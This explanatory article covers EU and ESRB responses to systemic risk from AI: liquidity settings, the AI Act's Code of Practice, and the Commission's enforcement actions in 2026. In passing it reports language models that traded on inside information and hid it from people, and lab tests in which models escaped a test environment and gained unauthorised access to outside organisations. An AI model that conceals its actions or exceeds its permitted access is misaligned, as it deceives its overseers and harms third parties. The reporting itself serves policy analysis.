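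### What the ESRB's committee proposed

In their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that regulators' existing tools would probably be sufficient with adjusted settings. One setting is the amount of cash and quickly sellable assets a bank must hold for a crisis. A bank with $100 billion in deposits needs $10 billion if supervisors assume that customers could withdraw 10 percent within a month, and $25 billion if they assume that AI agents could withdraw 25 percent. Supervisors could also demand more capital from a bank that used AI carelessly.

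The other proposals include labelling financial products that use AI and changing the rules on insider trading. The rule changes respond partly to experiments in which language models traded on inside information and then hid that they had done so from people. Labels would help customers choose an investment fund but would do little about systemic risk, because a label would not show how many other funds use the same model.

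Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest giving AI providers "skin in the game", so that they bear part of the loss when their models do harm. Investors already expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. The proposal directly addresses the market's main weakness, which is that others bear the losses from a provider's mistakes. But courts would first need clear rules on who is responsible when a bank follows a model's bad advice.

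According to the report, the risks from shared providers, similar models and cyberattacks may require changes beyond today's financial rules. AI companies are not financial institutions, and most are based outside the EU, so European financial authorities can't simply regulate them like banks. The report recommends that supervisors hire specialists, share costs across countries and, ideally, build their own AI. Supervisors who relied on commercial tools might have to trust the AI companies' assurances, much as they depended on banks to explain complex derivatives before 2008.

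### What the AI Act and its Code require

All providers of general-purpose models in the EU have duties on documentation and copyright. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

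The Code lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The table compares them with the main pathways to systemic failure.

| Pathway | Does the Code name it? |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes |
| AI agents that escape their operators' control | Yes |
| Mass persuasion of voters | Partly, under harmful manipulation |
| Outage of a shared provider | No |
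| The same error at many organisations | No |
| Trading agents that sell together | No |
| Disturbance of the power grid by data centres | No |
| Investment losses and rapid layoffs | No |
| Overloaded courts and public offices | No |

Providers must also look for other risks of the broad kinds in the Act's definition. Under the Code, they should consider how fast a harm could spread, whether it compounds and how hard it is to reverse. This is similar to how finance researchers think about contagion. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will look much beyond the four named risks. Those four were a compromise between people worried about extreme dangers and people worried about discrimination and other present harms.

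Some of the omissions make sense, because a model provider cannot know whether all of a country's banks have similar selling rules, and it does not run the power grid. Financial and energy regulators are better placed to deal with these dangers. But a financial regulator that can see which banks use a model cannot inspect it. That power belongs to the Commission's AI Office, which does not know which banks depend on the model. The two regulators would need to exchange this information routinely to find a shared flaw before it did damage.

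Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found across all 20 jurisdictions were legally binding.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

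Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The first hard cases came from laboratory tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

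On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had already provided insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

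Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the exemption covers such tests, the Commission may be unable to use the Act against a model that harms outsiders before its release.

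The Commission also has few people for this work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, according to an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, which calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them.

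### Discretion, incumbents and false comfort

Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues worry that "systemic risk" is so vague that officials can decide for political reasons which companies to burden. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can also model the same risk in reasonable but incompatible ways, and there is no agreed method for choosing between their models. The power to recall a model makes this discretion more serious, because a government could threaten a recall in a trade dispute. Regulators can limit the problem by publishing their criteria and data and hearing from the company before they decide. Banks, for example, can check how their Basel scores are calculated, even though the scores are crude.

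Rules can also give the companies they are meant to restrain an advantage over competitors. Compliance costs of €10 million a year would equal 0.1 percent of sales for a provider with €10 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with €50 million. A bank might also prefer a designated supplier because it assumes that the government would never let that supplier fail. British regulators stress that designation is not authorisation, but customers may still treat it as a mark of safety.

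Some critics call the Act's approach "risk theatre", because long reports can make a danger look controlled without reducing it. Finance has had similar failures. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed an EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Credit Suisse was on the list of systemically important banks and met its capital requirements, yet it lost its customers' confidence and had to sell itself to a rival in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list, but when it failed that month, the US government judged the danger to the system serious enough to protect all its depositors.

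Supervision can still reduce systemic risk despite these failures. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research that found banks posed less systemic risk after supervisors took action against them. But the list of important banks and the stress tests both missed failures in an industry with a century of detailed accounts, so regulators should expect to miss more with AI. At least some of their exercises should simulate the failure of a provider they have not designated as important.
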